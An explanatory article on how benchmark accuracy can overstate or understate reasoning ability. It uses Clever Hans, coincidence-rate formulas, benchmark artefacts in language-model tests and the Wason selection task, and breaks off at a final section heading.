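# Why accuracy can mislead about reasoning: stimulus design, template matching and measures of rule fidelity

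## What a benchmark score is taken to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with an answer key. Researchers usually report a solver's accuracy, the share of problems on which its final answer matches the key. The solver may be a person, an animal or a computer program. Accuracy doesn't show how the solver reached its answers. Suppose pupils must pick the larger of 3.62 and 3.4. One compares the digits after the point from left to right, sees that 6 is more than 4, and picks 3.62. Another picks 3.62 because it has more digits. Both are marked correct, and if the larger number has more digits in every question, both can score 100%. A question like 3.62 against 3.7, where the larger number has fewer digits, would distinguish the two methods.

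An *item*, or *stimulus*, is one test problem as the solver sees it, including its wording, layout and answer options. The *rule* is the relation between problem and answer that the test's designers want to measure, and it holds for every item of the same kind. For comparing decimals, the rule is to compare digits by place value. *Template matching* means choosing an answer from an item's surface features, or from its resemblance to known examples, without using the rule. "Pick the longer number" is a template, and its accuracy depends on which items the designers chose.

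### From score to ability

A teacher who sets twenty questions on decimals wants to know whether the pupil can compare decimals in general, including ones that are not on the test. Cognitive scientists call the observed score *performance* and the general ability behind it *competence*. They usually trace the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 work, and Firestone applied it to comparisons between people and machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Beger, Yi and colleagues point out in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) that most AI studies nevertheless report accuracy alone and assume it is a good proxy for competence.

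Written out, the inference from score to ability goes roughly like this:

1. The solver scored high on these items.
2. A solver with the ability would score high on them.
3. No other strategy open to the solver would score as well.
4. So the solver has the ability.

Line 3 is the hidden premise. Without it, the argument makes the same mistake as concluding from a wet street that it rained. The premise is about the items as well as the solver, and in the decimal test it is false. How strongly a score favours the rule over the template depends on the ratio of P(score | rule) to P(score | template). On the paper where the longer decimal is always the larger, both probabilities are 1 for a perfect mark (ignoring slips), so that mark does not help the teacher tell whether the pupil used the rule or the template.

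A case from 2024 shows how quickly people infer general ability from a high score. A pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering, scored 88% in its high-effort setting on a set of puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. François Chollet, who had designed these coloured-grid puzzles to measure a humanlike form of general intelligence, called the result "a genuine breakthrough". It may have been one, but as far as Beger and colleagues know, nobody had yet checked whether such systems solved the puzzles through the general concepts Chollet had in mind or through narrower regularities in the examples.

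A low score can mislead too. Millière and Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), describe a double dissociation, in which good performance can occur without competence and competence without good performance. They observe that psychologists studying people guard against both overestimating and underestimating competence, while researchers studying language models (programs trained to predict text) guard almost only against overestimating it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of underestimation. A false-belief test asks what a character with outdated information will think. A base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been further trained to answer questions, may fail this test simply because it cannot reply in the required format. It may still assign a higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong ones.

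Researchers disagree about whether competence is a useful notion for such systems. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes letting the probabilities a model assigns to strings of words stand for its competence, and its responses to prompts stand for its performance. This is workable where researchers have access to the probabilities. Line 3 still applies, though, because a model could assign a high probability to the right string by matching a template.

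### Clever Hans

In 1904 some German naturalists accepted something like line 3 about a horse. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes the free exhibitions that von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, gave in a Berlin courtyard. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. Asked for 2/5 plus 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10. He spelled words using a numbered table of letters, answered questions about the calendar, and indicated which note to drop from a dissonant chord. He also answered strangers while his master was away, which made deliberate trickery hard to believe. In September a commission of thirteen, including a circus manager and the director of the zoological garden, examined him and found no signals of any familiar kind. The commission did not conclude that he could think, although many newspaper readers supposed that it had.

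The psychologist Carl Stumpf, a member of the commission, made the hidden premise explicit in his introduction to Pfungst's book. He wrote that he had been ready to credit the horse with conceptual thinking as soon as a careful examination showed that nothing else would explain the facts. His co-worker Pfungst looked for another explanation that October and November.

In the main experiment, Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer. For the numerals, he showed Hans a card that none of the people present could see. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. He then repeated the problems with the answer known to the questioner. He alternated the two conditions so that tiredness or sulking could not explain the horse's failures.

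| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Tap the numeral on a card | 98% of 42 correct | 8% of 49 correct |
| Give the position of a named word in a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Add two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

In one run, von Osten questioned Hans without knowing the number on the card, which was 8, and Hans tapped 14. Once von Osten knew the number, Hans tapped 8. In tests with large blinders, Hans got 2 of 35 answers right when he could not see the questioner and 89% of 56 when he could, excluding 11 trials in which the observers were unsure what he had seen.

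Pfungst spotted the cue by watching von Osten. After posing a problem, a questioner would bend forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans would start tapping. When the count reached the expected number, the questioner's head would involuntarily jerk up slightly, and Hans would stop. Pfungst then made these movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4 but did not move until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Stooping to write a note was enough to start Hans tapping, even when no question had been asked.

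The rules "stop at the right number" and "stop when the questioner's head comes up" produced the same count whenever the questioner knew the answer, as he nearly always did at the exhibitions. The audience thought of each item as a sum, but for Hans the item included the questioner's posture. More exhibitions of the same kind would not have strengthened the case that Hans could do arithmetic. A single strategy covered all of the tapped answers, so the fractions, calendars and chords were not the independent evidence of a broad intelligence that they looked like.

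The results show very clearly that Hans was not calculating when he answered. Pfungst also concluded that Hans could not count at all, and Stumpf took the failure of four years of patient teaching as support for the old view that animals, at least up to the hoofed ones, are incapable of conceptual thought. These conclusions are much less certain, because Hans was only one horse and von Osten had rewarded him with bread and carrots for following a cue. Even a horse with some feeling for number might well have kept searching for the cue when it was missing.

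Some modern retellings place the signal in the questioner's face, including Samhita and Gross (2013) in *The “Clever Hans Phenomenon” revisited*. In Pfungst's own record, however, the most effective signal was the upward movement of the head, which worked even when the questioner turned his back. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complained that too many animal studies were still passing peer review without proper controls for cueing. He had just reviewed one in which the experimenter set out the choices and then watched the animal choose.

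### Memorising, guessing and slips

People often attribute a score that seems too high to memory or luck, and one that seems too low to carelessness. These explanations need to be distinguished from template matching because they call for different checks. Observers raised all three about Hans.

Memorising ties an answer to one item. A pupil who has memorised from the answer key that 3.62 is larger than 3.4 can't use that to compare 5.81 with 5.3, but a pupil who picks the longer number gets both questions right. New items therefore expose memorising, but they don't expose template matching if they are made in the same way as the old ones. Keeping test questions secret has the same limitation. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell lists contamination, where benchmark questions have appeared in a model's training data, separately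 from "shortcuts", where a model exploits unintended associations in the items. Between them she lists approximate retrieval, a term from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati for piecing together an answer from similar questions seen before. On the definition above, this is template matching, since it works by resemblance and carries over to new items. Two early authors attributed Hans's performance entirely to a prodigious memory, but Hans needed a questioner who knew the answers, and a horse that had memorised them would not have.

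A guesser's answers have nothing to do with the item, so with *k* equally likely options the expected accuracy is 1/*k*, and one can correct for it. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed accuracy and P_e is the accuracy expected from guessing. With two options and 75% correct, κ is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and a pure guesser averages 0. The correction does not account for template matching, so the pupil who picks the longer number still scores κ = 1 on the test paper where the longer number is always larger.

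Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, used this measure to look for templates in nineteen multiple-choice benchmarks for language models. They trained simple statistical classifiers to predict the correct option from crude features, such as which words and pairs of adjacent words appeared in the question or how readable it was. Although such classifiers cannot do legal or causal reasoning, their κ was well above zero on several benchmarks and near zero or negative on others. This is good evidence that some benchmarks reward surface features, but weaker evidence that language models use them. To test whether they do, the team compared the models' scores on items that the classifier had got right and items that it had got wrong. In a number of cases the models did better on the items the classifier had got right, particularly where the classifier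 was strong, but there were exceptions both ways, and the team calls its findings inconclusive. The models might also have done better on those items because telltale wording makes an item easier for a solver who applies the rule.

A slip is a wrong answer from someone who is using the right rule. A pupil who understands place value but misreads 3.62 as 3.26 will pick 3.4 as the larger number, so accuracy understates the pupil's competence. Beger and colleagues report similar cases in which AI models described a puzzle's intended rule but failed to produce the right output. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions whether it is fair for linguists to count every error against a model, since they routinely discount human errors of performance when they judge what speakers know.

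The distribution of errors can help distinguish occasional slips from template matching. Slips should become more common on long or fiddly items and otherwise scatter, while a template produces errors on exactly the items where its surface feature points away from the correct answer. A single mistake is weak evidence for either. When a questioner raised their head slightly too late, Hans gave one tap too many, which looked like a small lapse in counting. Pfungst ruled out miscounting because other errors were too large for it. When the questioner's back was turned to the counting frame, Hans answered 9, and later 14, for seven balls.

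### Is a template just a narrower rule?

One could object that "pick the longer number" is itself a rule, since it is definite and the pupil applies it consistently to numbers never seen before. If its only fault is that it fails on some items, it is a rule with a limited range, like most rules people use, and calling it a template only expresses disapproval.

Much of this is right. A template is a rule in the everyday sense, and the way the pupil works need not show that it is inferior. Here, "rule" has the narrower meaning of the relation that the test's designers want to measure, so the distinction between a rule and a template depends on their purpose. When a model's stated rule fits the examples but relies on an unintended pattern, Beger and colleagues call it unintended rather than incorrect.

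The distinction matters for behaviour because the two strategies differ in which changes to an item change the answer. In the earlier comparison of 3.62 and 3.4, changing 3.4 to 3.7 switches the answer by place value to 3.7 but leaves the answer by length at 3.62. Writing 3.4 as 3.4000 instead keeps its value the same, so the answer by place value is still 3.62, but a pupil who goes by length switches to 3.4000. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) uses nearly the same idea to explain linguistic competence: if fluent speakers do a task by relying on certain properties of the language, those properties determine their performance and other properties don't affect it. Hans also fits this pattern, since the number of taps changed when the head movement came late, even though the sum stayed the same.

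The criterion has limits. An investigator can try only so many changes, and success on them rules out only the templates they would have exposed. Real solvers rarely rely entirely on a template or entirely on the rule, so the result will often be a matter of degree. If the pupil keeps adding exceptions to the template until it gives the same answers as place value under every change, behaviour gives no reason to keep calling it a template. What is going on inside the pupil's head, or inside the model, is a separate question that no pattern of answers will settle.

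### Rule fidelity

*Rule fidelity* is the degree to which a solver's choices, stated rule or written steps follow the intended rule, scored separately from accuracy. The term is used here for a group of measures, not a single standard metric. To assess choices, an investigator varies the items as above and records which variations change the answer. To assess stated rules, the investigator asks the solver to state the rule and grades the statement separately from the answer. To assess written steps, the investigator checks the working line by line.

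These measures can disagree. Choices require the solver only to answer, but they distinguish only between strategies that the investigator has thought of. A stated rule can reveal a strategy that nobody expected, but only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer. For example, a pupil can recite the rule for place value and still pick the longer number. Written steps must also be faithful.

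## How the choice of test items lets a template score like a rule

The pupil who always picks the longer decimal would score only 50% on a test where the longer decimal is the larger one in half of the questions. The *coincidence rate*, written c, is the share of items on which a template and the rule give the same answer. It depends on both the template and the items, so c can differ between templates on the same test. A *design coincidence* is a property of the items, usually accidental, that raises c, such as a test writer's habit of giving larger decimals more digits.

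### From accuracy to rule use

Suppose a solver uses the rule on a share q of the items and the template on the rest. The rule always gives the correct answer and the template gives it on a share c, so the accuracy is

A = q + (1 − q)c

and solving for q gives

q = (A − c) / (1 − c)

This fraction has the same form as Cohen's kappa, with c in place of the accuracy expected from guessing. When c = 1, as on the test paper where the longer number is always larger, A is 1 whatever q is, and the fraction becomes 0/0.

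The formula assumes that the solver executes the rule without error and that its use of the rule does not depend on the item. Real solvers probably violate both assumptions. If c = 0.8 and q = 0.2, the formula gives an accuracy of 84%. But a pupil who used place value on exactly the items where length gives the wrong answer would score 100%, while one who used it only where length also gives the right answer would score 80%.

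The numbers in the next three cases are invented.

If a solver scores 86% on a test with c = 0.8, then q = (0.86 − 0.8) / 0.2 = 0.3, so the solver used the rule on only 30% of the items. Someone who used the template throughout would have scored 80%. The estimate is also imprecise, because dividing by 0.2 multiplies any error in the accuracy by five. With 100 items, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 93% for the accuracy, which corresponds to a q between zero and about 0.64.

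*A gap without a difference in rule use.* A solver takes a familiar and an unfamiliar version of a task and uses the rule on 30% of the items in both (q = 0.3). If c is 0.9 for the familiar version and 0.5 for the unfamiliar one, the accuracies are 93% and 65%. The 28-point gap comes entirely from the difference in c, but a researcher who sees only the gap could easily conclude that unfamiliar material impairs reasoning. When q is the same for both versions, the gap is (1 − q) times the difference in c, so it disappears only if the solver always uses the rule or the two sets of items have the same c.

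*A poor score with a lot of rule use.* Of the items on which the solver tries to apply the rule, let e be the share on which it slips and gets the answer wrong. Then

A = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)c

With q = 0.9, e = 0.4 and c = 0.2, the accuracy is 0.54 + 0.02, or 56%. Putting 56% into the simpler formula gives q = 0.45, half the true figure.

Errors in reporting an answer lower accuracy in the same way. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained several language models to reason in Greek. One scored 74.6% on mathematics, but 92.2% on the items where it put its answer on its own line as instructed. Those items may have been easier, so formatting may not explain the whole difference.

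Accuracy alone can't determine q when the template is unknown, because c is then unknown too. An accuracy of 86% is compatible with q = 0.3 if c is 0.8, with q = 0.72 if c is 0.5, and with no rule use if c is 0.86. More items of the same kind would make the accuracy estimate more precise but wouldn't narrow these possibilities. An investigator who can name the template can either write items on which the template and the rule give different answers, which makes c zero, or measure c by writing a program that follows only the template and running it on the test. Such a program is called a *baseline*, and its accuracy is the c of its template.

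### Lopsided answer keys

The crudest template gives the same answer to every item, and its c is the share of items that have that answer. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a logic test with the answers true, false and unknown, drawn from a pool with 891, 270 and 165 items in the three classes. A program that always gave the commonest answer would score 67% on this pool. Its *class-averaged recall*, the mean of its accuracies on the three classes taken separately, would be (100% + 0% + 0%) / 3, or 33%. (The pool still included 782 items that overlapped with the training text. The team later removed these, so the shares in the final test may differ.)

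Such a score can also be unstable. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos retrained one model with only the random seed changed, its accuracy on the true items fell from 84.7% to 17.3%, while its accuracy on the other two classes stayed about the same. They attribute the fall to a change in the answer the model defaults to when uncertain. This is plausible, since a loss of logical ability would probably have affected more than one class.

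An unbalanced answer key can also hide a difference between solvers. In *BIG-Bench Mistake*, the solver judges whether each step of a written solution is correct, and most steps are. On the test's object-tracking problems, *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) reports an ordinary accuracy of 84.85% for a Qwen model that had seen worked examples and 94.37% for the same model with a new prediction method. Averaging the accuracies on correct and incorrect steps, so that always answering "correct" earns only 50%, lowers these scores to 69.07% and 92.62%. The difference between them grows from about 10 points to nearly 24.

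A lopsided test set doesn't explain every suspicious score, however. *ChaosBench-Logic v2* (2026) attributes Llama 3.1-8B's 60.2% accuracy on true-or-false questions about dynamical systems to the model defaulting to "false". The model did lean that way, getting 88% of the false items right and 32% of the true ones. But always answering "false" would have scored only 50.5%, the share of items that were false. The average of the model's accuracies on true and false items was also 60%, so the lean cannot account for the ten points above chance.

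Many models seem to lean towards one answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on simple inferences about what is probable, and most had a fixed tendency towards "yes" or "no". Only nine exceeded a threshold set to distinguish models that follow the propositions from those with such a tendency.

The balance of answers may also differ between the conditions a researcher compares. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) trains models on logical statements with short proofs and tests them on statements with longer proofs. In one part of its data, 64.6% of the training statements are true, against 38.7% of the test statements. A solver who used the rule on 30% of the items and answered "true" on the rest would score 75% on the training mix and 57% on the test mix. Statements with longer proofs would seem 18 points harder even if proof length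 made no difference. The paper also reports class-balanced accuracies, which guard against this.

### Telltale words

In multiple-choice tests, the correct option often shares words or subject matter with the question. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,690 questions built from 118 rules that engineers wrote for industrial equipment such as boilers and chillers. A question describes the equipment and some sensor readings, and the solver usually has to choose the maintenance action that fits them.

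The baseline uses an *embedding*, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar content get similar lists. It picks the option whose embedding is closest to the question's, without evaluating the sensor conditions. Its accuracy was 52.73% when each type of equipment counted equally and 41.39% when each question did. On a harder version with ten options, the figures were 38.89% and 23.39%.

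The team's choice of wrong options probably explains much of this. For most questions, they took the wrong options from the 25 rules least similar to the rule being tested. That keeps a wrong option from being accidentally right, but it also makes the correct option likely to resemble the question most. In 23% of the questions, the solver must instead find the action that does *not* belong, and the same template should tend to fail on these. A matcher that reversed its choice on those questions would probably have scored even higher.

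De Silva and colleagues write that the template baseline beats 14 of the 29 language models on the ten-option version. But in their results table, it beats 16 models if each type of equipment counts equally and only 5 if each question does. They also write that it trails every model on the ordinary version, but it beats five there when equipment types count equally. The template clearly does better than guessing, but whether it beats half the models depends on how the scores are averaged.

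The wording of the answer options can be enough to identify the true one, even without the question. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a classifier that uses only six features of an answer, covering negation, hedging and length, and sorts true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one, is 0.715, where chance is 0.5. Without the negation features, the AUC drops to 0.592, presumably because the truthful reply to a misconception is often a denial. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that removing the most revealing pairs of answers lowered the AUC to 0.528 but left the ranking of models unchanged, so the ranking, at least, does not seem to have depended on these cues.

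In 2024, Pacchiardi and colleagues found that classifiers using only simple text features reached a κ above 0.2 on nine of the nineteen benchmarks they tested. On SpaceNLI, a test of spatial inference, and Corporate Lobbying, a legal test, κ was above 0.6. Language models' scores were distributed similarly on the predictable and unpredictable benchmarks, which suggests that the predictable ones were not just the easy ones.

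A shortcut can also give the correct answer by coincidence when people are tested. In the Wason selection task, a card puzzle used to study reasoning, choosing the cards that the question mentions is correct for some wordings and wrong for others.

### Narrow ranges

If a test writer draws quantities from a narrow range, a solver can learn the usual answer instead of working out each one. VSI-Bench contains questions about videos of rooms, such as how many chairs there are or how large a table is. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found that over half of its counting questions have the answer 2. Some objects, such as dishwashers, barely vary in size, so a solver can estimate the answer from the object's name alone.

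To measure how much such regularities can raise a score, the team used a language model that received only the text of the questions. They divided the test into five parts, trained the model on the questions and answers in four, scored it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had scored it on every part. Its score rose from 24.7 before training to 42.7 after.

A model can learn the same regularities without seeing the test. The team trained a video model on 10,000 questions made from the same templates but with different rooms. Its score with the video rose from 36.7 to 57.1, and its score without the video rose almost as much, from 25.9 to 44.7. The first increase, taken alone, would therefore probably exaggerate how much better the model had become at judging space. Much of it likely came from learning what the answers usually are, though the model may also have learned something about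 space that overlaps with this. After the team filtered out 54% of the questions, mostly the predictable ones, training raised the score with video by 17.4 points and the score without it by 11.7.

A rule can also be so simple that a small part of the item nearly determines the answer. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, used random machines with three internal states. Each machine reads letters one at a time and outputs 0 or 1 after every letter. The solver sees 30 letters and the first 29 outputs, and must predict the last output. Applying the rule means working out which state the machine is in.

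The best baseline ignores states. It takes the last five symbols, looks for earlier places where the same five occurred, and copies whatever usually came next. If it finds none, it tries again with fewer symbols. This scored 93.5%, while always giving the better of the two constant answers scored 68.9%. Even an exhaustive search through all possible three-state machines scored only 96.4%, because 29 outputs do not always determine the answer.

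Without a description of the machine, the language models in this experiment did worse than the template, and the best of them scored 88.7%. Putting this and c = 0.935 into the formula gives a q of about −0.74. A share cannot be negative, so the model cannot have been mixing an error-free rule with this template. It may have used a weaker template, or made errors in applying the rule or the template. When Gupta and colleagues told GPT-5 that the sequence came from a three-state machine and asked it to reason step by step, its accuracy rose from 83.6% to 96.7%, so its low score did not show that it was unable to apply the rule.

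### Option letters

The option labels A to D should carry no information about which answer is correct, but test writers often favour some positions. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, examined 11,990 four-option questions that a Ukrainian state commission published for the selection of appeal-court judges. The correct answer was A in 28.9% of them and D in 21.5%. Always answering A therefore scores slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, as does picking the longest option (27.8%) or the one with the most words (30.1%).

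These small advantages can be mistaken for a slight ability to recognise the right answer. With the question hidden, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, but it had answered A on 92% of the items. To separate habit from content, Ovcharov placed the correct option in each of the four positions in turn and averaged the results. A model that chooses by position alone is right in exactly one of the four arrangements, so it averages 25% however strong its habit is. The method works for any arbitrary code that a test writer can reassign, such as the colour of a button or the order of two pictures.

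### What a baseline can and cannot show

A successful baseline shows that its template would work on those items, but not that any particular solver used it. On *DiagnosticIQ*, the leading language model scored 73.59% and the similarity baseline scored 52.73%. The formula gives a q of 0.44, but this measures the model's rule use only if the model matched by similarity on all the other items, and the evidence is against this. In 60% of the questions, some words appear in both the question and exactly one option. De Silva and colleagues replaced these words with a placeholder, and the four leading models lost only 2.13 points on average, so they did not depend much on shared words. They could still have relied on similarity of meaning, which the embedding also captures and the placeholders leave largely intact. The test also doesn't cover the weaker models that scored below the baseline, which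 are more likely to have used the template.

The same dispute arose in research on natural language inference, where a solver judges whether one sentence follows from another. Classifiers that see only the second sentence score well above chance. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) took items that such classifiers got right and edited the first sentence so that the correct answer changed. Models trained on both sentences could still use the first to override the cue in the second. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) tested more tasks and datasets and found that models do rely on the partial cue in some of them. The earlier paper's title is therefore too sweeping, but the paper rightly warns that a classifier's success with only the second sentence doesn't show that a model trained on both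 ignores the first.

A baseline's score also depends on how the investigator runs it, because a classifier trained on a test's own answers can find cues that the model under evaluation has had no chance to learn. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that such a classifier scored 51% on MMMU-Pro, a visual test with ten options per question, without seeing the image or the question. On MMLU-Pro, another ten-option test, a Qwen model that was only prompted with the options, not trained on them, scored 23%, which is more than double the 10% expected from guessing but less than the same model scored after training.

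A model can also succeed on partial input without using a template. GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a test of college subjects, without seeing the images. But when Brown and colleagues trained their text-only model on MMMU's questions, its score did not rise (34.2 before, 33.6 after). They conclude that the answers given without images came mostly from general knowledge rather than from patterns in the test.

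*BenchMarker* (2026) draws a similar distinction using a multiple-choice item with the question removed, leaving only the options soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A solver might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a template, or it might infer that the question was about recycling and answer it correctly. To tell these apart, the researchers ask models to guess the missing question, and count a correct answer as a shortcut only if the guess is wrong. This method relies on the models' reports of what they inferred, which may not reflect how they chose.

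When a baseline fails, that rules out only the template it uses. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38.3% of Ovcharov's items correctly with the question hidden. He removed every item that Haiku got right in five or more of eight random orders of the options, which left 8,128 items. Haiku scored 20.4% on these, below chance, so by that measure the items could no longer be answered from the options alone. But GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, still answered 51.5% of them correctly without seeing the question. Ovcharov suggests that a model can recognise the one option that reads like real law.

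He had more success with items from LEXam, another legal test, whose options have the form "i and iii" and refer to statements in the question. With the question hidden, these options have no legal content to recognise, and the same procedure gave scores at chance.

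## The card selection task, where ignoring the logic is sometimes correct

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason devised a reasoning problem where we can work out by hand when a template will give the right answer. Four cards show A, K, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver reads the rule "If there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other" and must choose only the cards that need turning over to find out whether the rule is true of these four.

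Only an A paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule, so the solver has to turn over the A, which might have the wrong number on its back, and the 7, which might have an A on its back. The K can't break the rule, whatever number is behind it. Many people are tempted to turn over the 3, but it can't break the rule either, because an A behind it would fit and the rule doesn't cover any other letter. In general, "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so the correct cards to turn over are p and not-q.

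Stahl, Klauer and Erdfelder (2008), in *Matching bias in the selection task is not eliminated by explicit negations*, put the usual share of correct answers below 10%. The most common choices are the A alone and the A with the 3. Wason thought that people were looking for evidence to confirm the rule, a tendency known as *verification bias* or *confirmation bias*. Jonathan Evans suggested a simpler explanation called *matching bias*, in which people choose the cards that the rule mentions and ignore the word "not". With the rule above, a verifier and a matcher both choose the A and the 3, so researchers cannot use that rule to distinguish between them.

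### The same rule with "not" in different places

A "not" in either half of the rule changes the correct answer and separates the two explanations.

| Rule | Correct cards | Matcher's choice | Verifier's choice | Matcher's score, card by card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If A, then 3 | A, 7 | A, 3 | A, 3 | 50% |
| If A, then not 3 | A, 3 | A, 3 | A, 7 | 100% |
| If not A, then 3 | K, 7 | A, 3 | K, 3 | 0% |
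| If not A, then not 3 | K, 3 | A, 3 | K, 7 | 50% |

The matcher always chooses the A and the 3. This is the correct answer for "if A, then not 3", even though the matcher ignores the "not", because only an A with a 3 breaks that rule. The same choice is wrong on the other three forms. If only fully correct answers count, the matcher scores 0% on standard rules, 100% on "if A, then not 3" and 25% on a balanced set, which is the template's coincidence rate.

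The last column shows the percentage of cards that the matcher correctly takes or leaves. These scores average 50%, the same as tossing a coin for every card. A verifier also averages 50%, but scores 50% on each form and never gets a whole answer right.

Suppose a researcher tests a pure matcher, who ignores negation, on only two of the forms. With "if A, then 3" and "if A, then not 3", accuracy rises from 0% to 100%, and the researcher concludes that negation helps people reason. With "if A, then not 3" and "if not A, then not 3", accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, so negation seems to hurt reasoning. With "if A, then 3" and either form beginning "if not A", accuracy stays at 0%, and negation seems to make no difference.

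Real solvers show a weaker version of the same pattern. Stahl and colleagues gave 1,326 people one problem each online, with randomly chosen letters and numbers. The table uses the cards from the example above.

| Rule | Chose exactly the correct pair | Chose exactly the two named cards |
|---|---|---|
| If A, then 3 | 4% | 31% |
| If A, then not 3 | 41% | 41% |
| If not A, then 3 | 12% | 12% |
| If not A, then not 3 | 8% | 18% |

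Adding "not" before the 3 raised the share of correct answers from 4% to 41%. But people did not rely on matching alone, because they chose the two named cards much less often when the rule began "if not A". Pure matching would give the same figure in every row of the last column.

### Separating matching from verification

Evans and Lynch (1973), in *Matching Bias in the Selection Task*, systematically varied where the negatives appeared, so that matching and verifying would lead to different choices. They found significant matching on four independent measures. With matching cancelled out, they found no sign of verification bias, and people chose the logically correct cards most often.

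The effects of matching cancel out because the design varies whether the rule mentions a card independently of the card's logical role. Across the four forms, the number that could falsify the rule is the 7, the 3, the 7 and the 3, so the rule mentions it half the time. The same is true of the number that would fit the rule. A pure matcher therefore chooses the falsifying number and the verifying number equally often, in 50% of cases each. If people choose one more often than the other, averaged over the four forms, matching can't be the reason.

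The same calculation on the data from Stahl and colleagues' first experiment gives 40% for the falsifying number and 37% for the verifying one. If Wason's explanation were right, we would expect a strong preference for the verifying number, but the difference is small and in the other direction. This counts against verification as the general explanation. Some individuals may still verify, since a group average could hide them if about as many people had the opposite tendency.

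### Scoring the strategy separately from success

The same approach gives measures of rule fidelity based on choices. For each person, the *antecedent matching index* counts +1 for choosing the letter mentioned in the rule's "if" part (the antecedent) and −1 for choosing the other letter. The *consequent matching index* does the same for the numbers, using the "then" part (the consequent). The *logic index* counts +1 for choosing each card that the rule requires and −1 for choosing each card that it doesn't. The investigator averages each index over the four forms.

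| Strategy followed on every form | Antecedent matching | Consequent matching | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the rule correctly | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose the named cards | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Choose the cards that could verify | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose only the card that makes the "if" part true | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In Stahl and colleagues' first experiment the indices were 0.19, 0.25 and 0.43. All three differed reliably from zero, so on average people were matching to some extent and also responding to the logic. But the logic index came almost entirely from the letter cards, which contributed about 0.40, while the number cards contributed only about 0.03. People generally saw that they should check a card on which the "if" part is true, but a verifier would see that too. The hard part of the task is realising that the falsifying number also needs checking.

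Evans proposed a model in 1977 that treats the same problem as a mixture, and the supplement to *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses* sets it out. A share α of choices comes from reasoning and the rest from matching. Let g be the probability that reasoning leads to the falsifying number. Let m be the probability that a matcher chooses a card the rule mentions, and u the probability that a matcher chooses one it doesn't. Then the probability of choosing the falsifying number is

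αg + (1 − α)m when the rule mentions it, and

αg + (1 − α)u when it does not.

Subtracting the second from the first leaves (1 − α)(m − u). The reasoning term cancels, so this gap measures matching. For a verifying number, the model has only a matching term, either (1 − α)m or (1 − α)u. So when the rule mentions both numbers or neither, subtracting the rate for a verifying number from the rate for a falsifying number leaves αg, the contribution of reasoning.

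The model does not include verification. Krauth added it in 1982 and obtained a better fit. Both versions also wrongly assume that people decide about each card independently. In Stahl and colleagues' first experiment, the share of people who chose only the falsifying number rose from 3% to 7% when the rule contained "not" and therefore named that number. The share who chose it together with the A rose from 4% to 41%. If naming a card only made people more likely to choose it, regardless of their other choices, both shares should have grown by similar factors.

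Stahl and colleagues therefore fitted a *multinomial model*, which predicts how often people choose each of the 16 possible combinations of cards. Some of its parameters describe how people interpret the rule and draw inferences from it, and others describe independent choices of single cards. By the model's estimate, about a quarter of the answers came from independent choices, but these accounted for hardly any of the matching.

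The model fitted well only once it allowed for what its designers call a negative test strategy. People facing "if A, then not 3" may read it as denying "if A, then 3" and test that second rule in their usual way, which leads them to choose the A and the 3. They have understood and used the "not", yet they make the choice that defines matching. If this is right, someone who makes the choice expected from ignoring the logic may not have ignored it.

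The model's credibility is disputed. Four rule forms and 16 combinations give 60 frequencies that are free to vary, and the extended model used about 51 parameters to fit them in the first experiment, so a good fit was not a severe test. *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses* also objects that the model's inferential part predicts five selections that occurred less often than chance across 228 experiments. Even so, the supplement reports that the model fit better than several rivals. The indices are cruder and need fewer assumptions, but they can't distinguish a group in which everyone matches some of the time from one in which a few people match all the time.

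### Cards with "not" written on them

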